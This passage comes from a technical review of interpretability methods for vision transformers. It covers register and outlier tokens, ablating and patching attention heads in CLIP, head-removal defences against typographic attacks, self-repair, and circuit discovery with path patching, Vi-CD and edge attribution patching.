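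If such a token lies over empty sky, restoring it could recover much of the output, and the heatmap would then mark the sky as important to recognising an aeroplane. Kumar S and colleagues do not report the norms of their influential tokens, so it is unclear how much this contributed to the low correlation in CLIP. Recomputing the correlation without the outliers would help clarify this.

Baxevanakis and colleagues repeated these experiments on more models. In the largest DINOv2, outlier tokens again did better than ordinary tokens at ImageNet classification (68.3% against 50.0%). Outliers also did better in two smaller models, OpenCLIP-B and DeiT3-M, but there was almost no difference in DINOv2-S, which has no real outliers. In PVT, a transformer that reduces its grid in stages, high-norm tokens did worse than ordinary ones. The attention maps of DINOv2-L also had bright specks at tokens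 with unusual brightness but ordinary norms, so identifying outliers requires checking the norms themselves.

### Moving the outliers

In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025), Jiang, Dravid and colleagues found a way to choose where the outliers form. In OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, the outliers appear after the MLP block of layer 6, where fewer than ten of the block's neurons are consistently very active at the outlier positions. Similar neurons are active at the same positions in earlier layers. Jiang and colleagues call these register neurons and select the ten with the highest average activity at outlier positions. To move an outlier, they copy each selected neuron's highest activation to a chosen token and set the neuron to zero everywhere else.

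The outliers then formed at the chosen position, even when the researchers arranged several in the shape of a heart. The same edit to random neurons had little effect. The researchers could also move the outliers off the image altogether, into an extra token that starts as a vector of zeros. The model classified ImageNet images using text descriptions with 71.3% accuracy both before and after the move. In DINOv2-L, a probe on the extra token reached 84.5%, the same as a probe on the original outliers. This is strong evidence that an outlier's position can have almost no effect on what it does.

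Making a token an outlier also suppresses its local content. When Jiang and colleagues moved outliers onto misleading text in photographs, the text fooled CLIP in 7.5% of cases instead of 50.5%. Masking the text's pixels gave almost the same result, 7.6%.

Jiang and colleagues set the register neurons in OpenCLIP to zero, without moving the outliers anywhere, and accuracy fell from 71.3% to 55.6%. They then gave each attention head one extra fixed entry to attend to, averaged over 1,000 images and therefore the same for every picture. Accuracy returned to 71.3%. Their most important result for patching is that the model needed the outliers to perform normally but, for this task, did not need any information in them about the particular image, even though probes can read the class from outliers.

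A contribution that is the same in the clean and corrupted runs normally cancels out in a patching experiment. But noise makes plain areas speckled, so in the corrupted run the outliers may form elsewhere or not at all. Restoring a clean outlier could then repair the model's attention without supplying any information about the picture. One can test this by inserting an outlier from an unrelated photograph. If it recovers as much of the output as the clean outlier does, the effect does not depend on what the clean image shows. Parodi and colleagues used the same idea when they exchanged registers between images.

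Outliers do not fit well as an explanation for CAAP's low pointing score on DINOv2-L, because Jiang and colleagues first saw them in the eighteenth of the model's 24 layers, and Izadi and colleagues replaced activations only in the first 16. The inserted tokens do pass through the later layers, so the outliers could still contribute to the low score.

### What registers change

Darcet and colleagues removed the high-norm outliers from the patch tokens by training models with registers. Accuracy stayed the same or improved slightly. For DINOv2 on ImageNet, it rose from 84.3% to 84.8%. A heatmap over the patch tokens of such a model no longer has these outliers, but it also leaves out any influence that has moved to the registers.

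Register tokens can have a large influence on a model's output. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, studied four sizes of DINOv2 with registers. In the last attention block, they let the class token attend only to patch tokens or only to registers, and compared each result with the normal output. In the two smaller models, the patch tokens alone gave nearly the same image representation as the normal output. In the two larger models, they no longer did, and in the largest, the registers alone came closer to the normal output than the patches alone. For one image, the patch-only output had a cosine similarity of −0.0092 to the normal output, although the attention map over the patches looked clean.

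This result shows that the patch tokens attended to in the last block are a poor guide to what the output depends on. The large models may still use the object, because the registers must have received their information about the image from patch tokens in earlier layers.

Lappe and Giese also argue that registers in the largest model hold information specific to each image. The strongest register has an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 across images, but a few huge values dominate that figure. Layer normalisation shrinks those values before attention, so the model can still use the smaller differences. The fixed replacement that worked in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 may therefore fail in a much larger encoder.

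Removing outliers does not by itself make tokens correspond to the object. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (Shi, Yu and Yang, 2026) reports how often the patch token most similar to the class token lay inside the object's bounding box. The rate was 42.7% for a supervised ViT without registers and 41.5% with them. For OpenCLIP, the rates were 39.8% and 37.6%. ResNet, a convolutional network, reached 68.4% with its averaged features used in place of a class token. These figures measure similarity rather than causal effect.

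Shi and colleagues then masked image patches in the input of a ViT-B/16. Masking the half of the patches whose tokens most resembled the class token did not reduce accuracy, while masking the patches with the least similar tokens reduced it sharply. Background tokens resembled the class token even though the model did not need the pixels in their patches, probably because attention had carried information about the object into the background. When Shi and colleagues trained a smaller ViT with attention restricted to local windows in every layer, the share of images whose most similar token was inside the box rose from 50.1% to 59.8%, but accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.9%.

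After patching identifies an influential token, the experimenter can apply the same masking step to the square beneath it in the clean image and run the model again. If the output hardly changes, the token's influence probably comes from information gathered elsewhere or from a general role in attention. However, another square with the same evidence could also make up for the loss, and masking similar squares together would test for that.

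## Interventions on attention heads and MLP blocks

Restoring a token restores all the information accumulated at that position, regardless of which component added it. To identify the component, an experimenter has to replace a single term of the residual stream, such as the output of one attention head or MLP block.

### Isolating one component

To merge the 64-number averages from its 12 heads, an attention block in ViT-B multiplies them by a learned output matrix, which has a separate slice for each head. Multiplying one head's average by its own slice gives exactly the vector that the head adds to the token. For the class token, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, write this vector as

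x = Σᵢ αᵢ W zᵢ

where zᵢ is the vector of token i as it enters the block, αᵢ is the attention weight from the class token to token i, and W is a fixed matrix belonging to the head. To replace the head's output, the experimenter overwrites its 64 numbers before they reach the output matrix, either at every token or only at the class token. With the second option, the head still writes to the patch tokens, and later heads can pick up the information there. It is also possible to change only the weights αᵢ, which alters where the head gets its information.

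An MLP block never mixes tokens, so replacing its output at the class token changes how the network processes information already in that token, without blocking any information from entering the token through attention.

### Zero, average or another image

Suppose the zebra photograph has a score of 8 (zebra logit minus horse logit), and one head adds 5 of those points. The same head adds 3 points for an average photograph and 2 for the horse on the same grass. If no other component reacts, the three usual replacements give different answers:

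| Replacement | Score | Drop | What the drop measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 3 | 5 | Everything the head adds |
| Average over many images | 6 | 2 | What it adds for this image beyond its usual output |
| Its output for the horse | 5 | 3 | What it adds for the zebra but not for the horse |

Replacing the output of a head or MLP block with zero removes even the part that is the same for every image. Later layers may depend on that part although it carries no information about the particular image, as in the DINOv2 experiments where zeroing the registers did much more damage than exchanging them between images. Replacing the output with its average over a set of images keeps the constant part, but the result depends on which images are in the set. An average over zebra photographs would still contain the evidence for a zebra. Replacing the output with the one from another image is ordinary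 activation patching if that image is a matched counterpart. If the other image is random, the replacement is realistic but may add evidence for whatever that image shows.

### Direct and indirect effects

A head can affect the output directly, through the vector it adds to the final sum, or indirectly, by changing what later components do. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) gives the standard definitions from mediation analysis. Let Y be the score, a the head's normal output, a* its replacement, and M(a) the outputs of all later components when the head's output is a. Then

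total effect = Y(a*, M(a*)) − Y(a, M(a))

direct effect = Y(a*, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a))

To measure the direct effect, the experimenter replaces the head's output but holds the later components at their original values. In this report, the indirect effect is the total effect minus the direct effect.

For example, let the score be a + b, where a later head computes b = 1 + a/2. With a = 2, b is also 2 and the score is 4. If a becomes 0 and b stays at 2, the score is 2, so the direct effect is −2. If the later head recomputes its output, b and the score both fall to 1, so the total effect is −3 and the indirect effect is −1.

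Papers define direct and indirect effects differently. Vig and colleagues treated the change of sentence as the cause and the head as one route for its effect, so their "indirect effect" includes every effect that passes through the head. *HydraHead* (2026), on language models, holds later attention outputs fixed but lets later MLP blocks respond, so its direct effect includes routes through those blocks.

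### CLIP's output as a sum of heads

CLIP's final image vector is a linear projection of the class token, once the scale of the last layer normalisation is taken into account. It is therefore a sum of contributions from every head and MLP block, and each contribution is a vector that can be compared with a text. Gandelsman and colleagues used this decomposition to remove direct contributions by editing the sum, without running the network again.

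Replacing the direct contributions of all MLP blocks with their averages lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 75.25% to 74.12% in ViT-L/14, and by 1.7 to 3.2 points in two other models. Doing the same to all attention blocks except the last four also had little effect. The early layers and the MLP blocks still matter, because the late heads depend on their outputs.

Gandelsman and colleagues described the late heads by searching 3,498 sentences for those whose text vectors explained most of the variation in each head's output. Many heads had no clear theme, but some did. In ViT-L, one head best matched sentences such as "A photo with the letter V", and others matched colours, shapes or places.

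They then tested the labels on Waterbirds, where CLIP tends to confuse the bird with its background. They replaced the direct contributions of the heads labelled as responding to location with averages, and measured accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background. As a control, they removed ten random heads five times and kept the best result:

| Model | Accuracy before removal | Change with location heads removed (points) | Change with best random removal (points) |
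|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 45.6% | +11.9 | +6.7 |
| ViT-L/14 | 47.7% | +25.2 | +10.0 |
| ViT-H/14 | 37.2% | +6.1 | −0.2 |

The labels clearly helped, but a lucky random choice accounted for 10 of the 25 points gained in ViT-L. Without the control, the whole gain would have seemed to confirm the labels.

A second paper, *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024), examines how MLP blocks matter despite their small direct effects. It traces each neuron's output through all later attention heads to the image vector, keeping the attention weights at their normal values. In CLIP ViT-B/32, these second-order effects were largest in layers 8 to 10, just before or among the heads with large direct effects. Each neuron significantly affected fewer than 2% of images, and these often showed unrelated things, such as yachts and convertibles.

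Later work has applied the head decomposition to new problems. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) uses it to search for the sources of bias in ViT-L/14, and *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) describes heads from their weights, without using any images. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) splits heads further by neuron, because a model learns many more concepts than it has heads and each head has to handle several.

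### Where written words enter the class token

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) removed attention heads during the forward pass to defend CLIP against typographic attacks. They studied five OpenCLIP models, from ViT-B to ViT-bigG. For their main test set, ImageNet-100-typo, they took photographs from 100 ImageNet classes and wrote the name of a wrong class on each at a random position.

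Hufe and colleagues first trained two linear probes on the class token at every layer, one to predict the object and one to predict the written word. Object accuracy rose gradually with depth, while word accuracy stayed low in the early layers, rose sharply in the second half and exceeded 99% at the end in all five models. Attention blocks generally raised the accuracy of both probes and MLP blocks lowered it, so they looked for the responsible components among the attention heads.

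The probes show when the word becomes readable from the class token, but the network could recognise it earlier in the patch tokens, which the probes did not cover.

To rank the heads, Hufe and colleagues wrote text across the bottom two rows of patches in 10,000 photographs that had contained little text. For one image, a head's typographic attention score is

T = Σ_{t in text} Aₜ / Σ_{all patches t} Aₜ

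where Aₜ is the attention weight from the class token to patch token t. They added the scores over all images. On a 14 × 14 grid, a head that attended equally to every patch would score 2/14, or about 0.14 per image. In ViT-B, a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the mean, all in the second half of the network, and the probe's accuracy for the word began to rise quickly only after the layers that contained them.

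A head that attends to the bottom edge of every picture would also score well, because the text was always at the bottom. Scoring the same photographs without text would identify these heads. Attention weights also don't measure what a head copies from the tokens it attends to.

### Choosing heads by removing them

Hufe and colleagues used the score only to order the heads for testing, from highest to lowest. They removed each head together with those already chosen and measured accuracy on images with and without added text. They skipped a head if removing it did not improve accuracy on images with text. Otherwise they added it to the chosen heads, provided accuracy on images without text stayed within one percentage point of the original. The search ended when removing a head broke this limit or after ten skips in a row.

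Removing a head meant setting its output to zero at the class token but not at the patch tokens. The table gives accuracy in percent on the ImageNet-100 test images. The last column gives the accuracy of the unchanged network when a text detector located the writing and a program blurred it.

| Model | Heads removed | Clean images | Images with text | With text blurred instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
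| ViT-B | 8 | 74.36 → 75.00 | 46.94 → 66.84 | 68.52 |
| ViT-L | 29 | 79.76 → 79.52 | 51.90 → 72.22 | 75.12 |
| ViT-H | 24 | 83.74 → 83.40 | 54.08 → 75.34 | 79.98 |
| ViT-G | 29 | 83.24 → 82.58 | 46.70 → 68.76 | 79.56 |
| ViT-bigG | 26 | 85.06 → 84.72 | 61.90 → 78.64 | 80.84 |

ViT-G improved the most on images with text, by 22.06 points, and no model lost as much as one point on clean images. The improvement was 92% of that from blurring in ViT-B but only 67% in ViT-G, so much of the text's effect remained in ViT-G.

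Hufe and colleagues report removing at most 10.1% of heads. The maximum is for ViT-L, where they removed 29 of 288 heads, a total based on 12 heads in each of 24 layers. However, *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* counts 16 heads per layer in ViT-L/14, or 384 in all. That total would make the share 7.6%, unless the search covered only 12 heads per layer and so left a quarter of the model's heads untested.

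The search picked heads whose removal improved accuracy, so an improvement on similar images is expected, and results on other data are stronger evidence. On three sets of photographs with handwritten notes or similar text, removing the heads raised accuracy by 9 to 31 points. Hufe and colleagues also tested a CLIP model trained to classify skin lesions. Added text reduced its accuracy on one melanoma dataset from 84.1% to 62.1%, and removing heads they had selected on a different collection of lesions raised it to 81.4%.

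Combining the two defences tests whether removing the heads helps for some reason unrelated to text. If it does, it should also help on blurred images, but there it changed accuracy by between −1.08 and +0.02 points. The benefit therefore depends on legible text.

### Changing the attention weights

Hufe and colleagues also varied the strength of the intervention continuously. In each selected head, they set the class token's attention to itself to a chosen value α and rescaled its attention to the patch tokens:

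A′ = [α, (1 − α) · A* / ΣA*]

where A* is the original list of weights on the patch tokens. Suppose the weights are 0.2 on the class token, 0.6 on the text and 0.2 on the rest of the picture. With α = 0.6, the text gets 0.3 and the rest gets 0.1. A higher α therefore means less information from the image. (A figure caption in the paper describes the opposite direction, but the formula and the main text agree.)

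Increasing α reduced the written word's influence on the prediction, and decreasing α strengthened it. This shows that these heads' attention to the patches controls the strength of the attack, which setting their outputs to zero could not establish by itself. The experiment does not separate the effect of the text patches from that of the others, because α scales the attention to all of them together.

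One of the heads also seems to respond to text in ordinary photographs. In ViT-B, the head with the highest score (layer 6, head 5) attended more to patch tokens when an image contained added text. A second group among the original photographs also had high values, and many of these photographs contained watermarks or copyright notices. Hufe and colleagues suggest that when there is no text, the head stays inactive by attending to the class token.

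Setting α to 1 has a different effect from setting the head's output to zero, because the head then copies only from the class token, which may already contain information about the word from earlier layers.

### How specific the chosen heads are

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, provide the random comparison that Dyslexify lacks. They selected heads in the last fifth of each network with the help of sparse features, learned units that split a head's output into more interpretable parts, and set α to 1 in those heads. They then did the same to random sets of equal size from the same layers, 20 times per model. The figures are changes in accuracy, in points, on images with added text:

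| Model | Selected heads | Random heads, mean | Random heads, best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | +18.6 | −5.1 | +11.8 |
| ViT-L/14 | +14.6 | −0.8 | +11.7 |
| ViT-H/14 | +23.3 | +7.9 | +16.5 |
| ViT-g/14 | +18.5 | +4.8 | +16.4 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | +12.8 | −3.7 | +12.6 |

Removing the selected heads improved accuracy under attack more than removing any random set, though only by 0.2 points in ViT-bigG. In ViT-H, removing random heads raised accuracy under attack by nearly 8 points on average, probably because random sets from the late layers often include a few heads that carry text. An improvement under attack is therefore weak evidence about any particular head. Accuracy on clean images separates the sets more clearly, since removing random heads lowered it by 4 to 12 points on average and removing the selected heads lowered it by at most 3.3.

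Liu and colleagues also scored the heads with scrambled letter shapes instead of real words. The ranking of the heads hardly changed in ViT-B (rank correlation 0.978) and changed moderately in ViT-H (0.794). The score thus detects heads that respond to the look of writing, whether or not it is readable. In ViT-B, scoring with a blank border instead of text predicted the effects of removing single heads about as well as scoring with real words. Some of that model's "text heads" may respond to borders too, which adds to the doubt about scoring heads with text that is always at the edge.

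The selected heads also have legitimate uses. When Hufe and colleagues removed them, the models' accuracy at picking the word shown in a photograph from a list fell by 8 to 30 points. On ordinary photographs of aircraft, ViT-L lost 1.74 points, perhaps partly because airline names and other markings help to identify an aircraft. For ViT-bigG, Liu and colleagues reduced their loss on clean images from 3.3 to 0.4 points by suppressing a head only when its output was unusually large. Those heads evidently do something useful for ordinary images, though a small average loss on 100 classes can hide it.

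### Other routes for the text

After Hufe and colleagues removed the heads, ViT-bigG still picked the right word from the shorter list for 54% of images, so some information about the text remained. In an earlier paper by the same group, *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured how often CLIP predicted the written word instead of the object. They selected heads using random directions in each head's output and again set α to 1. On RTA-100, a set of typographic attacks, the rate of these errors in ViT-L fell from 39.0% to 21.2%.

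Suppressing more heads does not necessarily eliminate the written word's remaining influence on predictions. In ViT-H, accuracy on RTA-100 was 53.4% before the intervention, 66.5% with four heads suppressed, 76.3% with 15 and 75.9% with 24. The model still predicted the written word for 15.4% of images with 15 heads suppressed and 14.0% with 24. The remaining influence may come through earlier layers, which this search did not cover, or through many heads that each contribute a little.

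Different sets of heads can give nearly the same protection against typographic attacks. Liu and colleagues searched only the last fifth of the layers, so they could not have chosen the layer 6 head that Hufe and colleagues scored highest for ViT-B in Dyslexify. Yet accuracy on RTA-100 was 68.7% with their heads and 68.3% with those of Hufe and colleagues. An early head might matter mainly because it directs later heads to the text. If so, blocking either the early head or the later ones would work. Testing this requires interventions on the connections between heads, like those Żukowska and colleagues used to trace typographic attacks.

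A larger limitation is that Dyslexify acts only on the class token. Many vision-language models take the patch tokens as input, and heads can still write information about text there. For such models, Liu and colleagues set the selected heads to zero at every token. In the earlier paper, this improved answers to questions about images with misleading text by 1.0 to 1.7 points on average in Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3, and hardly at all in InternVL3.5. In the later paper, zeroing the selected heads gave almost the same accuracy on the easy and medium questions as zeroing one random set. It did better only on the hard questions, with 28 more correct answers out of 3,166. The clear result for CLIP's class token therefore does not carry over to language models that use the same kind of encoder.

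None of these experiments tests whether the heads are sufficient to transmit a word. One could test this by copying their outputs from a run on an image with "orange" written on it into a run on the same image without the text. If the prediction changed to orange, the heads' outputs would be sufficient to cause the error.

### Compensation after an ablation

Later components can make up for a missing head, which interpretability researchers call self-repair or the Hydra effect. Suppose the score is a + b again, but the later head now computes b = 2.5 − 0.75a. With a = 2, b is 1 and the score is 3. Setting a to 0 with b held fixed lowers the score to 1, so the direct effect is −2. An ordinary ablation lets the later head recompute its output, so b rises to 2.5 and the score falls only to 2.5. The measured loss is 0.5, a quarter of the missing head's direct contribution.

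*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures self-repair as the change in the output minus the change in the head's direct effect, which is −0.5 − (−2) = 1.5 in the example. It replaced the outputs of single heads in the language model Pythia-1B with those from other inputs, and found that the model partly compensated for the change in many heads in later layers.

Attention heads that are not dedicated backups can also compensate for removed heads. *Copy Suppression* (2023) removed three heads that GPT-2 Small uses to copy a name. Two other heads, which normally lower the copied name's score, then lowered it less and accounted for 39% of the compensation. Other heads that had contributed little became active.

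Compensation can even happen inside a single head. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) gives the example of a head with attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three tokens whose values are 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. If an experimenter blocks attention to the first token, the weights must still add up to 1, so nearly all the weight moves to the second token and the output stays close to 1. A written word usually covers several image patches, so blocking attention to only one of them could also leave the output almost unchanged.

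Layer normalisation adds a purely arithmetical form of compensation. Removing a head's contribution may shorten the final vector, and rescaling then enlarges what is left. Cosine similarity in CLIP has the same effect. For example, a vector with 6 units towards "zebra" and 8 in an orthogonal direction has a length of 10 and a cosine of 0.6 with "zebra". Removing 3 of the zebra units would reduce the cosine to 0.3 if the length stayed at 10, but the length falls to 8.54, so the cosine is 0.35.

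Gandelsman and colleagues' paper on second-order effects has one of the few relevant measurements for vision transformers. In CLIP ViT-B/32, they replaced the outputs of all neurons in layer 9 with their averages and let later layers respond, which gave an ImageNet accuracy of 52.3%. When they removed only the neurons' second-order contributions from the final sum and kept everything else at its normal value, accuracy was 29.6%. They attribute the 22.7-point difference to self-repair. This is plausible, but the first intervention also changes the attention weights and the inputs of later MLP blocks, while the second removes only contributions that travel along one kind of route, so the difference doesn't cleanly measure how much later components compensated.

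*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) uses a better control, though in a hybrid model rather than a pure vision transformer. It compares block ablations with perturbations of the same size and position that are unrelated to what the block computed. The compensation by later layers depended on the block's content, not just on the size of the disturbance. *Decoding Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that removing some heads barely changed a ViT's output, even though visualisations of their contents closely resembled the input, and suggests the Hydra effect as the reason. Another possible reason is that the output does not use the information those heads carry.

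Compensation can mislead a greedy search such as Dyslexify's. If either of two heads can carry a word without the other, removing one may not improve accuracy. The search would then skip the first head, restore it before testing the second, and skip that one too. Testing pairs or larger groups avoids this but takes many more runs. In other cases, removing a single head does help. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) removed each of the 144 heads in a ViT-B CLIP model separately, and some removals improved image retrieval, by up to 1.2% in mean recall. Removing all the harmful heads together improved it further.

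Removing a head can have no effect for reasons other than compensation by other components. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) studied a chest X-ray classifier suspected of relying on annotations in the images. Setting one suspected head to zero changed 5% of 200 predictions, with no significant difference between images with and without the spurious annotations. Setting three to zero changed 10%, but images without the annotations were affected at least as often as images with them. The paper concludes that the information is spread over more components than the three heads. But it chose those heads by how concentrated their attention was, so they may never have carried the relevant information. Copying their outputs between versions of the same X-ray with and without the annotation would be a more specific test.

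## Patching connections to find circuits

Replacing a head's output can show that the output matters, but not which later parts of the model use it. A head adds its vector to the residual stream, and every later block receives it. The layer 6 head that Hufe and colleagues scored highest for text in CLIP's ViT-B might pass a written word directly to the classifier, or only help later heads find the text. Patching the head changes both routes at once, so it can't distinguish them.

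An experimenter can separate these routes because the residual stream is a sum. The input to each block is the embedded image plus the outputs of all earlier heads and MLP blocks. An edge is the term that one component (the sender) contributes to the input of one later component (the receiver). Patching an edge replaces that term for a single receiver and leaves it unchanged for all the others.

Suppose again that a network's score is a + b, where the first head outputs a and a later head computes b = 1 + a/2. The first head outputs a = 2 in the clean run and a = 0 in the corrupted run.

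| Edges with the corrupted value | b | Score | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| First head → output | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| First head → later head | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Patching the whole head gives only the total effect, in the last row. The two middle rows show that two thirds of this effect goes directly to the output and one third goes through the later head. The two drops add up to the total here because the example is linear, unlike a real network.

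Path patching comes from research on language models. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of how GPT-2 Small chooses between two names, replaced the output of one attention head (the sender), held all other heads at their original values, and saved the resulting input to a chosen receiver. It then ran the model on the original sentence again, inserting only that saved value. This procedure excludes every route through another head, but MLP blocks between the sender and the receiver still pass the change on. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) generalized the method into a way to state and test claims about where a behaviour is located.

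### Testing a set of edges

A circuit, in this line of work, is a set of edges. To test one, the experimenter runs the network on the clean image, but lets only the circuit's edges carry values from that run. All other edges carry values saved from the corrupted run. The input to a component v is then

input(v) = Σᵤ [iᵤᵥ · zᵤ + (1 − iᵤᵥ) · z′ᵤ]

where the sum covers all earlier components u, z′ᵤ is the output of u in the corrupted run, and iᵤᵥ is 1 if the edge from u to v belongs to the circuit and 0 otherwise.

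*Have Faith in Faithfulness* points out that zᵤ is the output u computes during the test itself, when some of u's inputs may already be corrupted. If zᵤ were instead saved from a clean run, a late MLP block would pass on everything the intact network had computed by that point, and only the edges that end at the output could affect the score. Because zᵤ is recomputed, clean information reaches a component only through an unbroken chain of circuit edges from the image, so the test can support a claim about the routes that information takes through the network.

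The circuit is faithful if the network still performs the task under these conditions. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* measures this with the recovery score from earlier, applied to a whole set of edges.

### The Vi-CD graph

Żukowska and colleagues brought this kind of search to vision transformers in April 2026 with Visual Circuit Discovery (Vi-CD). Earlier searches for circuits in vision models had mostly selected neurons or channels without tracing how information moves between them.

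The senders in Vi-CD's graph are the embedded image, the attention heads and the MLP blocks. The receivers are the MLP blocks, the output, and one shared input for each attention block. A network with 12 layers of 12 heads, such as ViT-B, has the following edges:

| Receiver | Edges | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 12 attention inputs | 870 | 1 + 13 for each earlier layer |
| 12 MLP blocks | 1,014 | the same, plus the 12 heads of its own layer |
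| Output | 157 | 1 + 12 × 13 |
| Total | 2,041 | |

The shared attention input keeps the number of edges manageable. If every head had its own input, the 870 edges into attention would become 10,440 and the total 11,611. Many language-model studies give each head three inputs, since a head computes its attention weights from queries and keys but copies information through values. The total is then 32,491, the figure *Have Faith in Faithfulness* gives for GPT-2 Small, a network of the same shape. Żukowska and colleagues say that sharing cuts the number of edges by roughly the number of heads. That is true of the edges into attention, but the total falls by a factor of 5.7 compared with one input per head, or 16 compared with three.

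The simpler graph loses some detail. An edge from the text head in layer 6 to the attention input of layer 10 does not show which head in layer 10 uses the information, or whether the information changes where that head attends or what it copies. Each edge also covers all tokens together, so the graph cannot distinguish information sent through the class token from information sent through the patch tokens, or show how information moves across the image.

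### The pruning rule

Vi-CD starts with all 2,041 edges and removes the unnecessary ones. It takes this procedure from ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery), a method for language models. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) describes ACDC as starting at the output and working backwards, with a separate forward pass for every edge.

The search for a class circuit uses the 128 inpainted pairs described earlier. The program gives one edge its corrupted value and measures how much the result changes. If the change is below a threshold, the edge stays corrupted for the rest of the search. Otherwise, the program restores the edge's original value. It then moves to the next edge.

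Żukowska and colleagues call the measured quantity the target logit difference. They don't name a second class for comparison, so it is probably the change in the target class's own logit. If so, the search would also keep an edge that raises the zebra and horse scores equally, even though that edge doesn't help tell them apart. They set the thresholds to retain more than 80% of performance with as few edges as possible. The thresholds vary by class, from 0.016 to 0.072 for the supervised ViT-B and from about 0.0005 to 0.001 for OpenCLIP, whose scores are similarities and vary much less.

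Testing the edges one after another matters when some of them are redundant. In the max network from earlier, with the output 5·max(a, b) − 1, corrupting either token alone has no effect. A method that scores each edge separately in the intact network gives both edges a score of zero and discards them, so the resulting circuit fails. A sequential search discards the first edge it tests but keeps the second, because removing that one as well lowers the output by 5 points. This circuit works, but the order of testing alone determines which of the two edges it contains.

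Losses that are each below the threshold can also add up over hundreds of removals. The finished circuit therefore needs a separate test. Żukowska and colleagues use classification accuracy for this test instead of the logit they used for pruning.

### Estimating every edge at once

A search of this kind is slow. One pass over 2,041 edges with 128 images takes about 261,000 runs of the network for a single circuit. Attribution patching replaces most of these runs with an estimate from gradients. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied it to edges. If L is the measured quantity and e the value on an edge, then

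L(e corrupted) ≈ L(e clean) + (e corrupted − e clean)ᵀ · ∂L/∂e

with the gradient taken in the clean run. The formula treats L as a straight line, so the predicted change is the slope times the distance.

For an edge from u to v, the distance is the change in the sender's output, and the slope is the gradient at the receiver's input:

score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ)ᵀ ∇ᵥL

This method, edge attribution patching (EAP), needs a forward pass on each of the two inputs and one backward pass. In the Vi-CD graph, these passes produce 157 vectors of change, one for each sender, and 25 gradients, one for each receiver. Each of the 2,041 scores is the dot product of a sender's vector and a receiver's gradient.

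The estimate fails where the score is far from linear in the edge's value. Suppose a score depends on an edge as min(e, 2), with e = 3 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Patching the edge lowers the score by 2. But at e = 3 the curve is flat, so the gradient and the estimate are both zero. In a small language model completing the documentation of a Python function, Syed and colleagues found only a weak match between estimated and true effects (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were about twice as large as the true effects. EAP was still better than ACDC, on average over three tasks, at recovering circuits that people had found by hand. Syed and colleagues recommend running EAP first to discard most of the edges, then running ACDC on the rest.

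*Have Faith in Faithfulness* introduced a variant with integrated gradients, EAP-IG, which averages the gradient over several inputs between the corrupted and the clean one:

score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ)ᵀ · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥL(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))

Here x and x′ are the embedded clean and corrupted inputs, and k runs from 1 to m. If the edge in the example moves evenly from 0 to 3, five steps give slopes of 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.6, and the estimated change is −3 × 0.6 = −1.8, close to the true value of −2.

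For language models, this blend exists only as vectors, since no sentence lies halfway between two others. In a vision transformer, the step from pixels to patch tokens is linear, so blending the vectors amounts to blending the two photographs, for example into a translucent zebra over grass. The result is a well-defined image but unlike most of what the network saw in training, so gradients computed on it may be less informative than those computed on a natural image.

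On six tasks with GPT-2 Small, the circuits from EAP-IG were at least as faithful as those from EAP. Both methods recovered many of the components in circuits found by hand, but *Have Faith in Faithfulness* concludes that overlap with a known circuit cannot replace testing whether the new circuit works.

Gradient estimates still require a corrupted input. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that matched pairs of clean and corrupted inputs are easy to build from sentence templates but much harder to build for natural behaviours, and therefore argues for methods that need no pairs. Matched pairs are also hard to build for photographs.

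### How the methods compare on images

Żukowska and colleagues adapted EAP and EAP-IG to the reduced graph and compared them with Vi-CD on the supervised ViT-B and OpenCLIP ViT-B/32. For ViT-B, Vi-CD retained near-perfect accuracy on the target class with about 200 edges, fewer than 10% of the total. EAP-IG needed about ten times as many edges for comparable accuracy, with little difference between 3, 5 and 10 steps. EAP was barely better than removing edges at random. Results for OpenCLIP were similar.

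The 10% is a share of the reduced graph's edges, so it is not comparable to the 1% to 2% of GPT-2's edges that *Have Faith in Faithfulness* aimed for. In that paper's graph, each head has three separate inputs, and one edge into a shared attention input in the reduced graph corresponds to 36 edges into those separate inputs.

EAP looks much better in a second benchmark. *Inside-Out* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses circuits to predict how well vision transformers cope with unfamiliar images, and compares several methods of finding them. It replaces the edges outside a circuit with average values instead of values from an inpainted image, and compares the whole output distribution with the normal one. The figures below, from its supplement, give the average distance from perfect faithfulness over all circuit sizes in ViT-B/16, so lower is better. Color-MNIST consists of coloured digits.

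| Method | Color-MNIST | Waterbirds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.748 | 0.754 | 0.732 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.095 | 0.271 | 0.360 |
| EAP | 0.103 | 0.299 | 0.376 |
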